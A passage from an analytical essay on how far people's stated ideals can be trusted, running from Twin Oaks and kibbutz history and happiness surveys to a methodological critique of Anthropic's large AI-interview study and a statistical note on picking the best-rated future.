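| Appointed planners and managers instead of elected leaders | Kept, but members gained more say |
| A four-hour working day | Never reached; about 40 hours a week, including housework and child care |
| More labor credits for unpopular jobs | Tried, then replaced by one credit per hour for any job |
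| Children raised by the community | Tried in a separate house, then largely handed back to parents |
| Behavioral science as the basis of daily life | Tried, then dropped as a shared belief |

Members of Twin Oaks named their children's house Degania, after the first kibbutz. Twin Oaks and the kibbutzim had different cultures and theories of childhood, but both tried housing children outside their parents' homes, and both gave it up. Together, the two cases are stronger evidence against the idea than either would be alone, though Twin Oaks is not a fully independent test because its members knew about the kibbutz and it had few children.

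The four-hour day failed for another reason. Skinner imagined a well-equipped town of about a thousand people. Twin Oaks began with eight people and very little money, and it has rarely had more than about a hundred members. Members earned much of their income by making hammocks. There is no evidence that they tried short hours and preferred long ones, so their working week is weak evidence of whether people would value a four-hour day if they could afford it.

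Behavioral science faded partly because the membership changed. Many later members came for equality, feminism or country life and had no particular interest in Skinner. Turnover can lead a commune to abandon its founding theory even if nobody in it changes their mind. If a commune starts with forty behaviorists, and each year people who don't care about behaviorism replace a random quarter of its members, only nine or ten of the original forty will be left after five years.

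Kuhlmann saw a problem in the novel *Walden Two*. Its community runs smoothly because its designer, Frazier, has arranged everything and the other members are content to leave government to the planners, but the readers most inspired to start such a community tended to see themselves as Frazier. A vision may attract people partly because of the position they imagine having in it, and most people who join the community will not get that position.

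### Are the members happy?

In 2018, the Norwegian biologist Bjørn Grinde and three colleagues published *Quality of Life in Intentional Communities*, the largest survey of well-being in such communities. It drew 913 responses, and Longreads reports that the people contacted lived in 174 communities in the United States and Canada. Members rated their life satisfaction higher than people in most of the comparison groups did.

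The way the survey recruited people makes its results hard to interpret. According to Grinde's account of the project, *Happiness in Communal Life*, the Foundation for Intentional Community helped contact communities, and respondents entered a cash lottery. Schaub's invitation, in *Are People Happier Living in Community?*, was open to every adult living in an intentional community and told them that communities might have something important to teach the mainstream. Members who were proud of their community had much more reason to spend 25 minutes on the questionnaire than members who were about to leave. People who had already left were not invited.

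The survey therefore has the same gap as one that leaves out the women who went back to work. Researchers could close it by surveying people when they arrive and again a few years later, even if they have moved away.

A member's satisfaction does not show that the founders' ideal was right. Longreads describes a man named Nichols who had lost faith in corporations and government and decided that joining a community was "just a more comfortable way of living right now". He could be happy there without caring how the community divides its income. Likewise, members of an ecovillage founded to reduce their environmental footprint could be content even if it failed to do so.

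Communities also choose their members. Abramitzky found that people who moved from cities to kibbutzim had earned less before moving than similar people who stayed, even though kibbutzim screened applicants to keep out those who would bring the average down. The Forward's *Why The Idea Of An Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always A Myth* objects that kibbutzim practiced equality while excluding unskilled people and Jews who were not of European descent. That title overstates the case, since members did share their income for decades. But a country cannot turn away its low earners, so the success of equal pay among selected members is weak evidence that it would work for everyone.

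### Does revising an ideal refute it?

There is a good case for treating a founding vision as provisional, and judging it by whether it gives people a place to find out which parts of it they want. Both communities did poorly if judged by how much of the vision survived. But the founders of Degania had to guess what communal life would be like, while parents in the 1970s knew what it was like to leave a one-year-old with the night watch. The parents' preference was much closer to an informed one, and they used the democratic government the founders had given them to act on it.

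This defense needs limits, because otherwise no vision could ever count as having failed. One limit is to ask whether a change served the founders' ends or gave them up. Moving the children home kept shared care and probably made the nights better, so it corrected a means to the founders' ends. But it did nothing for equality between men and women, which had been one of those ends, and Aviezer and colleagues report that women took less part in community life as the family grew stronger. The safety net likewise preserved mutual aid but gave up equality of income.

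Members who gave up part of a founding vision may have learned something about what they valued, or only about what they could afford. Parents who went into debt for a child's bedroom were showing what they wanted, but a kibbutz that ended equal pay to stop its engineers from leaving may have wanted equality as much as before. Kibbutzim that came through the crisis with money kept full equality about twice as often as the average kibbutz, which suggests that many of the others gave it up reluctantly. But about three quarters of the wealthier ones moved away from it too, and debt explains their decision much less well.

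## Ideals compared with choices, and how values change

Researchers who study forecasts, lottery wins and marriages often count it against an ideal if people turn out less happy than they expected. That is fair only if people were seeking happiness. Kibbutz parents who went into debt for a child's bedroom, for example, may just have thought that a small child should sleep near her parents, and may not have expected to be happier for it.

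Income is the standard example. *Ecological Engineering* treats people's strong preference for income as evidence that they think it will make them happier. Since extra income has little effect on happiness once people can meet their basic needs, the paper concludes that they are poor forecasters. But the preference alone doesn't show that people expect income to make them happier, because someone can take the better-paid of two jobs knowing that she would be happier in the other.

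### Choosing the less happy option

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people which option in a pair would make them happier (or, in some versions, more satisfied with life) and, separately, which they thought they would choose. The participants were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. In one pair, a job paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep, while another paid $140,000 and left time for six.

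The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time on average. The table shows the disagreements among Cornell students, excluding those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Happier with | Would choose | Students (%) | Opposite pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an interest | A practical career | 35 | 3 |
| More sleep | More pay | 23 | 1 |
| A more social college | A more selective college | 22 | 3 |
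| A concert | A birthday | 15 | 7 |
| More time | More money | 14 | 5 |
| Visiting family | Saving the airfare | 12 | 5 |
| An apple | An orange | 3 | 2 |

In every scenario that set money against something else, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier. If students had answered carelessly, the last two columns would be about equal, as they are for the fruit. Part of the gap comes from asking each person both questions, which may suggest that the answers should differ. When the researchers asked each person only one question, the average gap between choice and expected happiness shrank by about a third.

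To find out what people gave up happiness for, the researchers had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. The next best were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status. These mattered more in the larger decisions. In the choice between an apple and an orange, happiness accounted for 56 percent of the variation, and the other aspects added 2 percentage points. In the choice between an interest and a career, happiness accounted for only 24 percent, and the other aspects added 13 points.

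UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* reports that only 7 percent of the students said any mismatch between their answers was a mistake, though 23 percent thought they would regret one. Many explained that they were weighing their own happiness against that of family and friends, or a short-lived pleasure against a long career. They had not yet lived with any of these choices, so their confidence is weak evidence that they chose well. But a student who picks the practical career while predicting that it will make her less happy has not made the error that *Ecological Engineering* describes.

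Two trial questions at the end of a repeat survey were about whole societies. Most students would rather have been born in 1990 than in 1950 and also expected that they would be happier. Among those whose answers conflicted, more chose 1990 while expecting to be happier if born in 1950 than the reverse. The pattern was similar when students compared a world in which women had gained political and economic freedoms with one in which they had not. If people would accept being somewhat less happy to live in a freer society, becoming less happy later doesn't show that they were wrong to want one.

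The 83 percent depends on the options the researchers offered. Some Denver patients chose between a career that would leave a legacy and one with an easier life and a good income, at three levels of income. At any one level, about 12 percent chose the career they expected to make them less happy, but 22 percent did so at one or more of the three levels. More people would presumably give up some happiness if the researchers offered them the right options.

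### Real jobs

Accepting a hypothetical job has no real consequences, so the same four economists studied a decision that does in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, 2014). American medical students rank the hospital programs where they would like to train for the next three to seven years, and a central system matches them to places. Students have months to gather information, and the system gives them almost no reason to misstate what they want.

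The researchers surveyed 561 students shortly after they had submitted their rankings and before they knew the results. Students rated each of their top four programs on expected happiness, life satisfaction and a version of Cantril's ladder, and also on features such as prestige, location and social life. The researchers could then estimate how much weight each feature had in students' rankings and how much it had in their expected happiness. In their model, if two programs differ only by 20 points out of 100 on one feature, the chance that a student puts the better one first is

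1 / (1 + e^(−0.2β)),

where β is the weight of that feature. For prestige, β was 2.5 in the rankings and 0 for expected happiness. The more prestigious program would therefore win 62 percent of the time if students were choosing a place to train, but only 50 percent if they were picking out the place where they would be happiest. Social life worked the other way, with a β of 1.6 in the rankings and 3.3 for happiness, which gives 58 and 66 percent. Students also gave their partner's wishes much more weight in the rankings than in their expected happiness.

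Students' willingness to accept a few miserable years for the sake of a happy career seems to explain little of the difference. The researchers also asked how happy students expected to be in their first ten years of practice, in the rest of their careers and after retirement. Even with all four periods combined, the weights still differed substantially from those in the rankings.

The ladder matched students' choices most closely. When students placed two programs on different rungs, they preferred the one on the higher rung 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for expected happiness. This is encouraging for stated visions, since the ladder question is about the "best possible life" and people evidently include more than happiness in that. But students had reported their rankings a few minutes earlier and may have adjusted their ratings to match, so Benjamin treats these figures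 as upper limits.

A ranking of options can also match what people choose even when the weights behind it are wrong. If one hospital is better in nearly every respect, any sensible weights will rank it first. The weights matter when someone has to trade one good thing for another, as when the bookkeeper gives up company for free time.

### Weighing the parts of a life

Researchers can estimate such weights without asking anyone what they would prefer. *Life satisfaction and sustainability* recommends collecting life satisfaction ratings from many people in different circumstances and working out statistically which circumstances go with high ratings. It argues that people are the only experts on how good their present lives feel, but are not experts on how a hypothetical change would affect them. The method avoids forecasting errors, but the medical students' answers suggest that it may give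 too little weight to things people want for reasons other than satisfaction.

Three of the same economists, with a new colleague, tried the opposite approach in 2014. They compiled a list of 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics, and used a trade-off task like the one Populace uses to estimate how much weight about 4,600 Americans gave to each. With these weights, a small change in someone's life changes her well-being by roughly

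(weight of aspect 1 × change in aspect 1) + (weight of aspect 2 × change in aspect 2) + …

Happiness and life satisfaction had some of the largest weights, but aspects related to family, health, security, morality and meaning, and freedom of choice had weights at least as large. When people voted on national policies instead of making personal choices, political rights and compassion towards the poor also had large weights. People in Cantril's interviews likewise gave political goods more prominence when they thought about the nation.

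These weights apply only near a person's present life, which seriously limits their use for judging ideals. Suppose the bookkeeper has 4 units of free time and 4 of company, and her well-being is the product of the two, 16. One more unit of either would add 4, so a survey would correctly give them equal weight. If a life without work gave her 10 units of free time and 1 of company, the equally weighted total would rise from 8 to 11, but her actual well-being would fall from 16 to 10.

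If people prefer a balance of goods to a lopsided mixture, judging a distant future by today's weights can make it look too good but not too bad. A future that scores worse than the present is therefore worse for the person. One that scores better may not be better, so the method can rule out some visions but can't confirm any.

Its designers accept that people's answers to such abstract choices don't exactly match their preferences, since some will pick whatever sounds admirable. They still think it better to rely on people's own priorities than on experts'. They also mention an argument that considered answers may be a better guide to welfare than behavior, because people may leave impulses they don't endorse, such as racism, out of their answers.

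### What people say they would pay

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice has real consequences. Economists usually measure it by asking some people how much they would pay for something, asking others to pay for it with real money, and dividing the first average by the second.

James Murphy and colleagues (2005) collected 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. In the median of the 83 comparisons, the stated amount was 1.35 times the actual amount. A minority of studies had much larger ratios, which pulled the average well above the median. The overstatement was smaller when people chose between options than when they named a sum. There was weak evidence that it was larger for public goods, such as environmental protection, than for things people buy for themselves.

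Jerrod Penn and Wuyang Hu (2018) repeated the exercise with a much larger body of studies, and people again tended to overstate what they would pay. Some ways of asking reduce the bias. An interviewer can warn people beforehand that respondents usually say they would pay more than they do, or ask people how sure they are and count only those who are confident.

If everyone exaggerated what they would pay for everything by 35 percent, their priorities would stay in the same order, but unequal exaggeration can reverse that order. Suppose the bookkeeper says she would pay $60 towards a cleaner river and $48 for a cello lesson, but would actually pay $30 and $40. She says she values the river more, but would spend more on the lesson. If people exaggerate more about public goods, that would be a particular problem for visions of an ideal society, which consist mostly of public goods.

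However, her payment may understate how much she wants a clean river. Her $30 makes no visible difference to the water, and if everyone else contributes, she can enjoy the clean river for nothing. She might gladly vote for a $60 tax on every household, including her own. The value she places on a public good may therefore lie between the amount she states and the amount she pays.

### What choices leave out

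Private choices are also imperfect evidence of what a person wants. Of the medical students, 17 percent said the ranking they had submitted wasn't their true order of preference. Very few had made a mistake, and only about 5 percent of the whole sample had ranked strategically. Most of the others mentioned their families or where they needed to live. These rankings may show what a household wanted rather than what the student wanted, but the same could be said of the choice of a bookkeeper who keeps working because her husband worries about money.

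Temptation also makes people act differently from how they would like to act. In the 2012 surveys, some people said which option they would choose and then which one they would want themselves to choose. The answers differed in 28 percent of cases. Someone might expect to stay up late and wish she would go to bed. A record of what she did would contain only the late night. The records of clicks and viewing time that some companies use to train AI systems also leave out what people wish they would do.

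Habit is harder to detect because people may not experience it as a conflict. A woman who has driven to work for twenty years may keep driving after a good train line opens, without comparing the two. Limited options can also hide a preference. If no employer in town offers a two-day week, nobody can choose one, and an economist who looks only at choices will find no sign that anyone wants it. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that self-reports may sometimes be more informative than real choices, for instance when social pressure or bargaining within a family distorts what people do.

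When people's choices don't match their stated ideals, the reason matters more than the size of the gap. If a bookkeeper says she wants to play the cello but never does, an investigator could remove one obstacle at a time. He might pay for a teacher, then arrange a fixed hour with a friend who plays the piano. If she still doesn't practice, her claim looks doubtful.

### A standard that moves

According to *Determinants of Well-Being*, welfare economists usually count a person as well off to the extent that her preferences are fulfilled, whatever those preferences are. This view is awkward if her preferences change before they are fulfilled.

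Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) studied whether people expect to change, using surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some people reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the changes that 28-year-olds predicted with those that 38-year-olds remembered. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. The researchers called this the end of history illusion, because people seem to think they have just become the person they will remain.

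They also asked how much people would pay now to see their current favorite band in ten years' time. The average was $129. Other people said how much they would pay to see, in the coming week, the band that had been their favorite ten years earlier, and their average was $80. If tastes fade as much in the next decade as they did in the last, people were offering about 60 percent too much for the future concert. (Both sums are hypothetical, so hypothetical bias may inflate them, though it should affect both groups.)

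People may remember more change than they predict either because they underestimate how much they will change or because they exaggerate how much they have changed. Someone who likes to think she has matured, for example, may remember her younger self as shallower than she was. Quoidbach and colleagues checked their personality results against a survey that had measured the same Americans about ten years apart, and the remembered changes were closer to the measured ones than the predictions were. This supports the view that people underestimate how much their personalities will change, but the study had no similar check for values, which matter more here.

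Harris and Busseri (2019) questioned whether the illusion extends to life satisfaction, using a study that had surveyed the same people three times. Repeated surveys let researchers compare the ratings people remember or expect with the ones they gave at the time. Schwandt's data give good reason to doubt that people always underestimate change in life satisfaction. The young Germans in that data expected their satisfaction to rise over five years, but it didn't, so they overestimated how much it would change.

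A person can also change a good deal while her ideal stays the same. The bookkeeper may switch from the cello to the piano and still want a life with music in it. The general parts of a vision are therefore probably more reliable than the specific ones, though the researchers in the band experiment didn't ask participants about anything as general as music.

### Four days in Texas

Values can also shift within days if people get information and a chance to talk. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for moderated small-group discussions. The groups also question experts who disagree with one another. At the end, everyone retakes the survey.

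In September 2019, more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) compared participants in the event, called America in One Room, with a control group who answered the same questions but did not attend.

The participants changed their minds a good deal, mostly in ways that brought the two parties closer together. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live and work in the United States fell from about 80 percent before the event to about 40 percent afterwards. Democrats became less keen on some expensive proposals, such as government bonds for every newborn child. Republicans and Democrats also felt more warmly towards each other. The control group did not show comparable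 changes, so news events that weekend can't explain the shifts.

Information may not explain all of the change. People who have spent four days with their opponents may soften their answers out of goodwill, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of learning the facts. The organizers also chose what went into the briefing materials. And the questions were mostly about policies. A Republican who changed his mind about sending immigrants home may still want the same kind of country, and have only decided that the policy wouldn't bring it about.

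It is less clear whether the changes last. When the researchers contacted people again about a year later, those who had attended differed from the control group in both their voting intentions and their actual votes, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement. That is a lasting effect of the weekend, but someone can follow politics more closely and still drift back to her old opinion on immigration. If she does, it is not obvious which opinion is better informed, because she may have forgotten the facts that persuaded her or may no longer feel pressure to agree with a friendly group.

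### Approaching informed preference

Benjamin defines preferences as the choices a person would make under certain idealized conditions, and says that researchers can never observe them directly. But researchers can introduce these conditions one at a time and observe what people choose. People in the residency system face real stakes and have months to prepare. Participants in a deliberative poll receive facts and hear opposing arguments. People who are surveyed repeatedly gain experience between surveys.

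A change in a person's answer is easiest to interpret when she can say what caused it. Suppose the bookkeeper reads that women who stopped working at fifty lost touch with most of their colleagues, and she now wants two days a week at the office. If she says she changed her mind because of what she read, and it is true, her second answer is probably closer to her informed preference. If she changed her mind after a pleasant weekend and can't say why, it is harder to know which answer to trust.

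Researchers could also test whether there is a stable answer. In a deliberative poll, they could give half the participants the arguments for a society without paid work on the first day and the arguments against it on the last, and reverse the order for the other half. If both halves end up with much the same view, the order hasn't determined the result. If each half sides with whatever it heard first, the participants are like the adviser who imagined living two lives and preferred the one she imagined first, and another weekend of discussion may not help them.

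## Asking people what future they want with AI

A deliberative poll gives a few hundred people several days to think. By contrast, over one week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to spend ten to fifteen minutes describing what they wanted from AI and what they feared. In all, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results on 18 March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

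Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude with special instructions, conducted the interviews. It asked everyone the same core questions and wrote follow-up questions based on their answers. The central question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then read each conversation and assigned the person's main wish to one category.

| What people most wanted from AI | Share (%) |
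|---|---|
| Professional excellence: handing over routine work to concentrate on harder work | 18.8 |
| Personal transformation: growth, health, emotional support | 13.7 |
| Life management: schedules, planning, less to remember | 13.5 |
| Time freedom: more time for family, friends, hobbies and rest | 11.1 |
| Financial independence | 9.7 |
| Societal transformation: curing disease, reducing poverty | 9.4 |
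| Entrepreneurship | 8.7 |
| Learning | 8.4 |
| Creative expression | 5.6 |

The order depends a good deal on how the answers are categorized. In Anthropic's coarser grouping of the same answers, about a third of the visions are about making room for life (more time, money or peace of mind) and about a quarter are about better work. Work comes first in the table but second in this grouping.

The rule of one category per person adds to the problem. Suppose a bookkeeper says she wants AI to do the payroll so that she can leave at three and practice the cello. That could be time freedom, life management or creative expression, and Claude has to pick one. But fears could go into several categories, and people named 2.3 on average. So the 11 percent who wanted free time and the 22 percent who worried about jobs and the economy aren't comparable.

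The magic wand question also asks for a use of AI, which is much narrower than an ideal life. Someone whose ideal future contains less AI has no natural way to say so. The question is also personal. Three participants have posted what they say are their transcripts, and in all three the interviewer asked what they would choose if AI could help them "with anything in your life". Only 9.4 percent of people had a main wish about society, but as in Cantril's interviews, a personal question probably understates how many people care about it.

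The regional differences also resemble Cantril's results, because people seem to hope for what they lack. The wish to own a business was most common in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, where people described AI as a way to get around a lack of capital. North Americans were more likely to want help managing a busy life.

### Uncovering a wish or supplying one

Anthropic reports that many people began by talking about productivity but named something else when the interviewer asked about the hope behind it. A wish to automate email, for example, became a wish for more time with family. One office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had left time to cook with their mother. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* concludes that the first answer hid a deeper one.

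People want automated email for what it lets them do, so asking what it is for moves the conversation from means to ends, where they may be better judges. The question also doesn't push everyone towards family, since nearly a fifth of people were still classified under professional excellence. When the interviewer asked the programmer who wrote *anthropic research subject #80,508* what he would do with the time he saved, he said he wanted to direct his own projects, like the conductor of a symphony. The participant in *what the ai* wanted to work on indie games more often.

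But "What's the larger hope?" assumes that there is one, so a person who simply dislikes email has to come up with something grander. Repeating such questions also tends to lead away from work, whatever the person values. The bookkeeper wants the payroll done so that she can leave at three, wants to leave at three to see her friends, and wants to see her friends because they make her happy. All of these answers are true, so her category depends on where the interviewer stops, and the longer it keeps asking, the more her answers resemble everyone else's.

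Sometimes the interviewer went further and suggested the deeper value. In *Interview with Claude* (2025), a visual effects artist with ADHD asked for an assistant that would keep a calendar up to date and order groceries. The interviewer replied that "the deeper goal is to free up mental bandwidth" for work that mattered and asked if that was right, and the artist said yes.

The interviewer's paraphrase was fair, because the artist had already talked about not having to worry about forgetting things. The artist also added, without being prompted, that they wanted to do as well as people without ADHD. But the interviewer introduced the phrase "mental bandwidth", which also appears in Anthropic's summary of what a third of people want. If Claude suggests a value, the person agrees, and Claude later sorts the transcript, some of the values it finds may be ones it suggested. One transcript can't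 show how often this happened.

The interviewer's instructions would help to settle this. Anthropic (2025) says it included the researchers' hypotheses about each group in the instructions for an earlier trial with 1,250 professionals. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) complain in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* that the company did not disclose which prompts or hypotheses shaped the follow-up questions in the December study. An interviewer told that researchers expect people to want more family time could easily read that wish into an ambiguous answer.

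An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. The interviewer could ask some people only "Can you say more?" and ask others about their larger hope. A third group could hear a plausible but unsupported paraphrase, for example that the artist wants a tidy calendar in order to impress clients. If people agree with that just as readily, their agreement is weak evidence of what they want. Anthropic could also count how many people changed category between their first answer and their last, which would require no new interviews. Its main report says only that "many" did.

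### Steps towards a vision

Eighty-one percent of people said that AI had taken a step towards their vision. The Next Web calls this "a remarkably high fulfilment rate", but people could report a step while still being far from what they envisioned.

The question may also have encouraged people to say yes. In the three posted transcripts, the interviewer asks people to describe a time that "felt like a step toward that vision", without first asking whether AI had taken one. Two of the three examples are only loosely related to the person's wish. The participant in *what the ai* wanted help with 3D modeling and described getting unstuck on a software project. The artist in *Interview with Claude* described starting a forgotten rendering job from a plane, and mentioned AI only when the interviewer asked what part it had played.

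Even if the 81 percent figure were accurate, it would not show that people value the result. It doesn't measure their moods or their satisfaction with life, and people can take a step towards a future they want and dislike it once they get there. The most common kind of step, at 32 percent, was faster work, which gives people more free time only if they don't fill the time saved with more work. Half of all participants mentioned saving time as a benefit, but 18 percent mentioned gains that proved illusory, nearly all of whom spoke from experience. A freelance software engineer in France said that his ratio of work to rest had not changed. By contrast, a software engineer in Japan left work on time and picked up his daughter from daycare, one of the study's closest examples of someone getting what they wanted.

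Some people already regretted what they got from AI. A participant in South Korea had talked to Claude instead of a friend during a difficult time, lost the friend, and called it "a stupid choice". People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Anthropic points out that these people worried more about getting what they wanted than about not getting it.

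If that is right, people have doubts about their own visions that a survey of hopes alone would miss. But the interviewer asked about developments "contrary to your vision or what you value" shortly after people had described their vision, which would keep them on the same subject. Anthropic replies that if question order explained the link between hopes and fears, the link should be about equally strong on every subject, but it ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times what chance would produce. That is a reasonable reply, though some hopes also have more obvious downsides than others.

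The sample also leaves out people who gave up on AI. Someone who hoped AI would free up her evenings, found that it didn't, and closed her account would not have received the invitation.

People may also describe their own use of AI as closer to their ideals than it is. In the trial with professionals, Anthropic found that 65 percent said AI mainly helped them with tasks rather than doing the tasks for them. In the company's records of Claude conversations, only 47 percent of tasks fitted that description. The two figures come from different people, some of whom may have reworked Claude's output after the conversation ended, so the gap does not prove self-deception. But all 125 of the creative professionals said they wanted to stay in control of their work, and many then described moments when the software had made the creative decisions. One artist said the split was 60 percent AI and 40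 percent his own ideas.

A better check would be to record people's visions and return to them later. Anthropic said in March 2026 that its next interviews, with a small group of users, would look at whether Claude was improving people's lives over time in the ways they wanted. Its terms for interviews from 23 March 2026 onward allow it to combine a person's answers with summaries of how they use Claude, and to compare the same person's answers across studies. It had apparently published no results on well-being by early October 2026.

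*anthropic research subject #80,508* is one participant's account of rereading his transcript three months later. He was surprised by how little his thinking had changed. He had since used AI for the research he had wanted help with, and was pleased with it. He also thought the biggest question was what kind of person one becomes by relying on AI, and said he had no great answer yet. Three months is short, and people who publish their own transcripts are presumably more reflective than most.

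### People who did not volunteer

Anthropic acknowledges two main biases. Participants were active users who already found Claude worth using, and the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. The company also dropped people who did not answer the question about concerns, which cut 112,846 responses to 80,508, according to Particle News. Those who gave up halfway may have had less patience with an AI interviewer or with AI in general.

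A survey that Anthropic (2026) published in June shows how much answers depend on who is asked and what the question is. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who never use AI, in November and December 2025, and Anthropic weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17.

Curing diseases such as cancer came first, at 48 percent, followed by helping people with disabilities, at 36 percent. Only 23 percent picked making life easier. By contrast, fewer than one in ten of the Claude users had a main wish that was for society. Much of this difference must come from the questions, since a list reminds people of things they wouldn't have thought of, and people who can choose three answers can include a generous one. And "curing cancer", like "no one goes hungry" in Karnofsky's survey,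 is a single improvement with no visible downside.

The two groups differ most on work. Claude users' most common wish was to hand routine tasks to AI so they could do better work. The Americans in the survey were asked about 14 tasks in their own jobs, and a majority wanted no AI involvement in most of them. Even for research and data analysis, where they rated AI highly, nearly half wanted none. A company that planned the future of office work from its users' wishes would be ignoring many people who want something else.

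Global Dialogues, which the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project has run since 2024, surveys people in many countries, regardless of whether they are customers of a particular company. Each round recruits roughly a thousand people online. Participants answer fixed and open questions and vote on each other's written answers. The voting is an advantage over one-to-one interviews. If five people in a thousand suggest that AI should never make a decision about a child without a human present, a count of mentions would put support for the idea at half a percent, but a vote might show that nearly everyone agrees.

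However, a small round of a thousand people spread over sixty countries averages about seventeen per country, too few to show what people in Kenya or Peru want. People who join online panels also differ from their neighbors in some ways. And because agreeing with an attractive sentence takes only a second, people may vote for visions that sound good without having thought about them.

### Who does the asking

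Cotter and colleagues, who do qualitative research at Penn State, have a more basic objection to Anthropic's method. They argue that an AI interviewer can collect data but can't take part in the shared human understanding that gives an interview its meaning. It has no life history, so it can't consider how its own background affects what people tell it. They suggest that someone who grew up poor may talk about debt more comfortably with an interviewer who also grew up poor.

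That may be true, but the same person might tell a machine things she would be ashamed to tell a professor. Several of Anthropic's participants praised AI for not judging them, though they already liked talking to Claude. To find out, researchers would have to assign similar people at random to human and AI interviewers. Cotter and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that readers need to know what assumptions shaped the questions and the analysis.

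This matters more because Anthropic has an interest in the answers. It says the interviews help shape how it builds Claude, and its terms for the December sessions allow it to use the responses to improve its models and services. Anthropic has good reason to seek honest answers, since they can help it make useful products, but it also gains from a report that people want a great deal from AI and are already getting some of it. It chose the questions, categories and quotations, and used its own product to interview people and sort their answers.

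*Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, makes this criticism of a second analysis of the same interviews, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026). In that analysis, Claude rated how much more productive each person had become, from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.1. The interviewer had not asked people for such a rating, and 42 percent gave no clear indication either way. Anthropic says some of its inferences could be wrong and recommends checking them with structured surveys. But flyingpenguin's complaint that only insiders reviewed the classification would apply equally to the nine categories of wishes, and no independent group seems to have re-sorted the December interviews to see whether it gets the same shares.

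Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't make its results false. It released all 1,250 interviews from its trial so that others could examine them, although its report on the December study offers selected quotations. It has also published findings unfavorable to AI companies. In the American survey, only 15 percent of respondents trusted those companies to decide how AI is developed and used, fewer than trusted any other institution on the list. Some people who describe their hopes to a developer may therefore not want that developer to be the one acting on them.

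### Working through the consequences

A magic wand grants a wish without side effects, but other researchers have asked people to consider side effects too. In Particip-AI, a survey that Jimin Mun and colleagues published in 2024, 295 people proposed uses for AI. They then imagined the harms and benefits of developing a use and of not developing it, and said whether anyone should develop it. Their proposals were more about personal life and society than about business, and what they expected to happen without the technology significantly influenced whether they thought it should be developed.

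Asking about both futures seems a clear improvement, since a vision's appeal usually depends on what it is compared with. The bookkeeper may want AI to do the payroll until she imagines the office without her job in it, or may want it more when she imagines ten more years of payroll. The exercise makes her consider more consequences, but she is still predicting them and can't learn from it whether she is right. People in 2024 were also picturing much weaker systems than those now in use.

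*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop about the future of a whole society. It first asked participants to "Imagine it's ten years from now: picture the world you want to live ..." They then reasoned backwards from that world to what would have to happen to bring it about, a method called backcasting. Groups of seven to nine people stayed together for three sessions, on the vision, the actions and the research still needed.

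The groups largely agreed that they wanted shared prosperity, social justice, strong communities, democratic control of technology and a healthy environment, with AI as a shared resource serving these ends. But their proposals for action differed. Some would have legally required companies to open up their models, while others would have made openness depend on whether it could cause harm. Some prioritized opening more systems, and others prioritized ensuring that ordinary people could use those already open.

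The agreement is weak evidence about what the public wants. Seventy-five people had registered, most of them based in the United States and more than half from universities, and the organizers had looked for expertise in open-source software, human rights, justice and sustainability. Such a group was unlikely to dream of a competitive society run by large companies. The workshop was also about openness, which participants named as a foundation of the good future, so part of their answer may have come from the setting, much as part of the artist's may have come from Claude. The researchers disclose that the person who led the analysis had also helped to run the workshop, and that the other authors had taken part.

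The disagreements are more informative, because nothing in the invitation list made them likely. The organizers chose not to press for consensus, and Smith and colleagues found most of the tensions by comparing written proposals that would be hard to carry out together, rather than by watching people argue. Some participants may have left without noticing that they disagreed. Two people can both ask for "democratic governance" of AI when one means that a public body must approve each model before release and the other means that anyone may download and change it. A survey that stopped after the first session would have recorded them as wanting the same future.

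## Methods for turning stated visions into goals for AI

People can use the same words for different futures, so developers who build a system to act on people's visions have to decide how to interpret them. The simplest approach is to take the words literally. Developers could describe many possible futures, ask people to rate them, and have the system pursue the one rated highest.

### Picking the best-rated of a hundred futures

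Suppose people rate 100 futures for appeal. Each future also has an actual value, meaning how good people would find it if they lived in it. Assume that appeal and value together follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, that they correlate at 0.3 across futures, and that the 100 futures are independent random draws from the possibilities. The highest of 100 such draws lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the favorite's expected value is

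0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean.

The highest-rated future is a better choice than one picked at random, and someone who knew only the ratings could not choose better. But it is much less good than its rating suggests, because overrating helped it come first. It has a little over a one in five chance of being worse than the average future.

The disappointment grows as the list gets longer. The best-rated of 10,000 futures is about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in appeal but only about 1.2 in expected value. A capable AI system could search through far more than 10,000 futures. It could also write descriptions designed to be irresistible, so the futures would no longer be random draws. The result also depends on the bell shape of the distributions. If enormous misjudgments are more common than enormously valuable futures, the most appealing future on a very long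 list may be hardly better than average.

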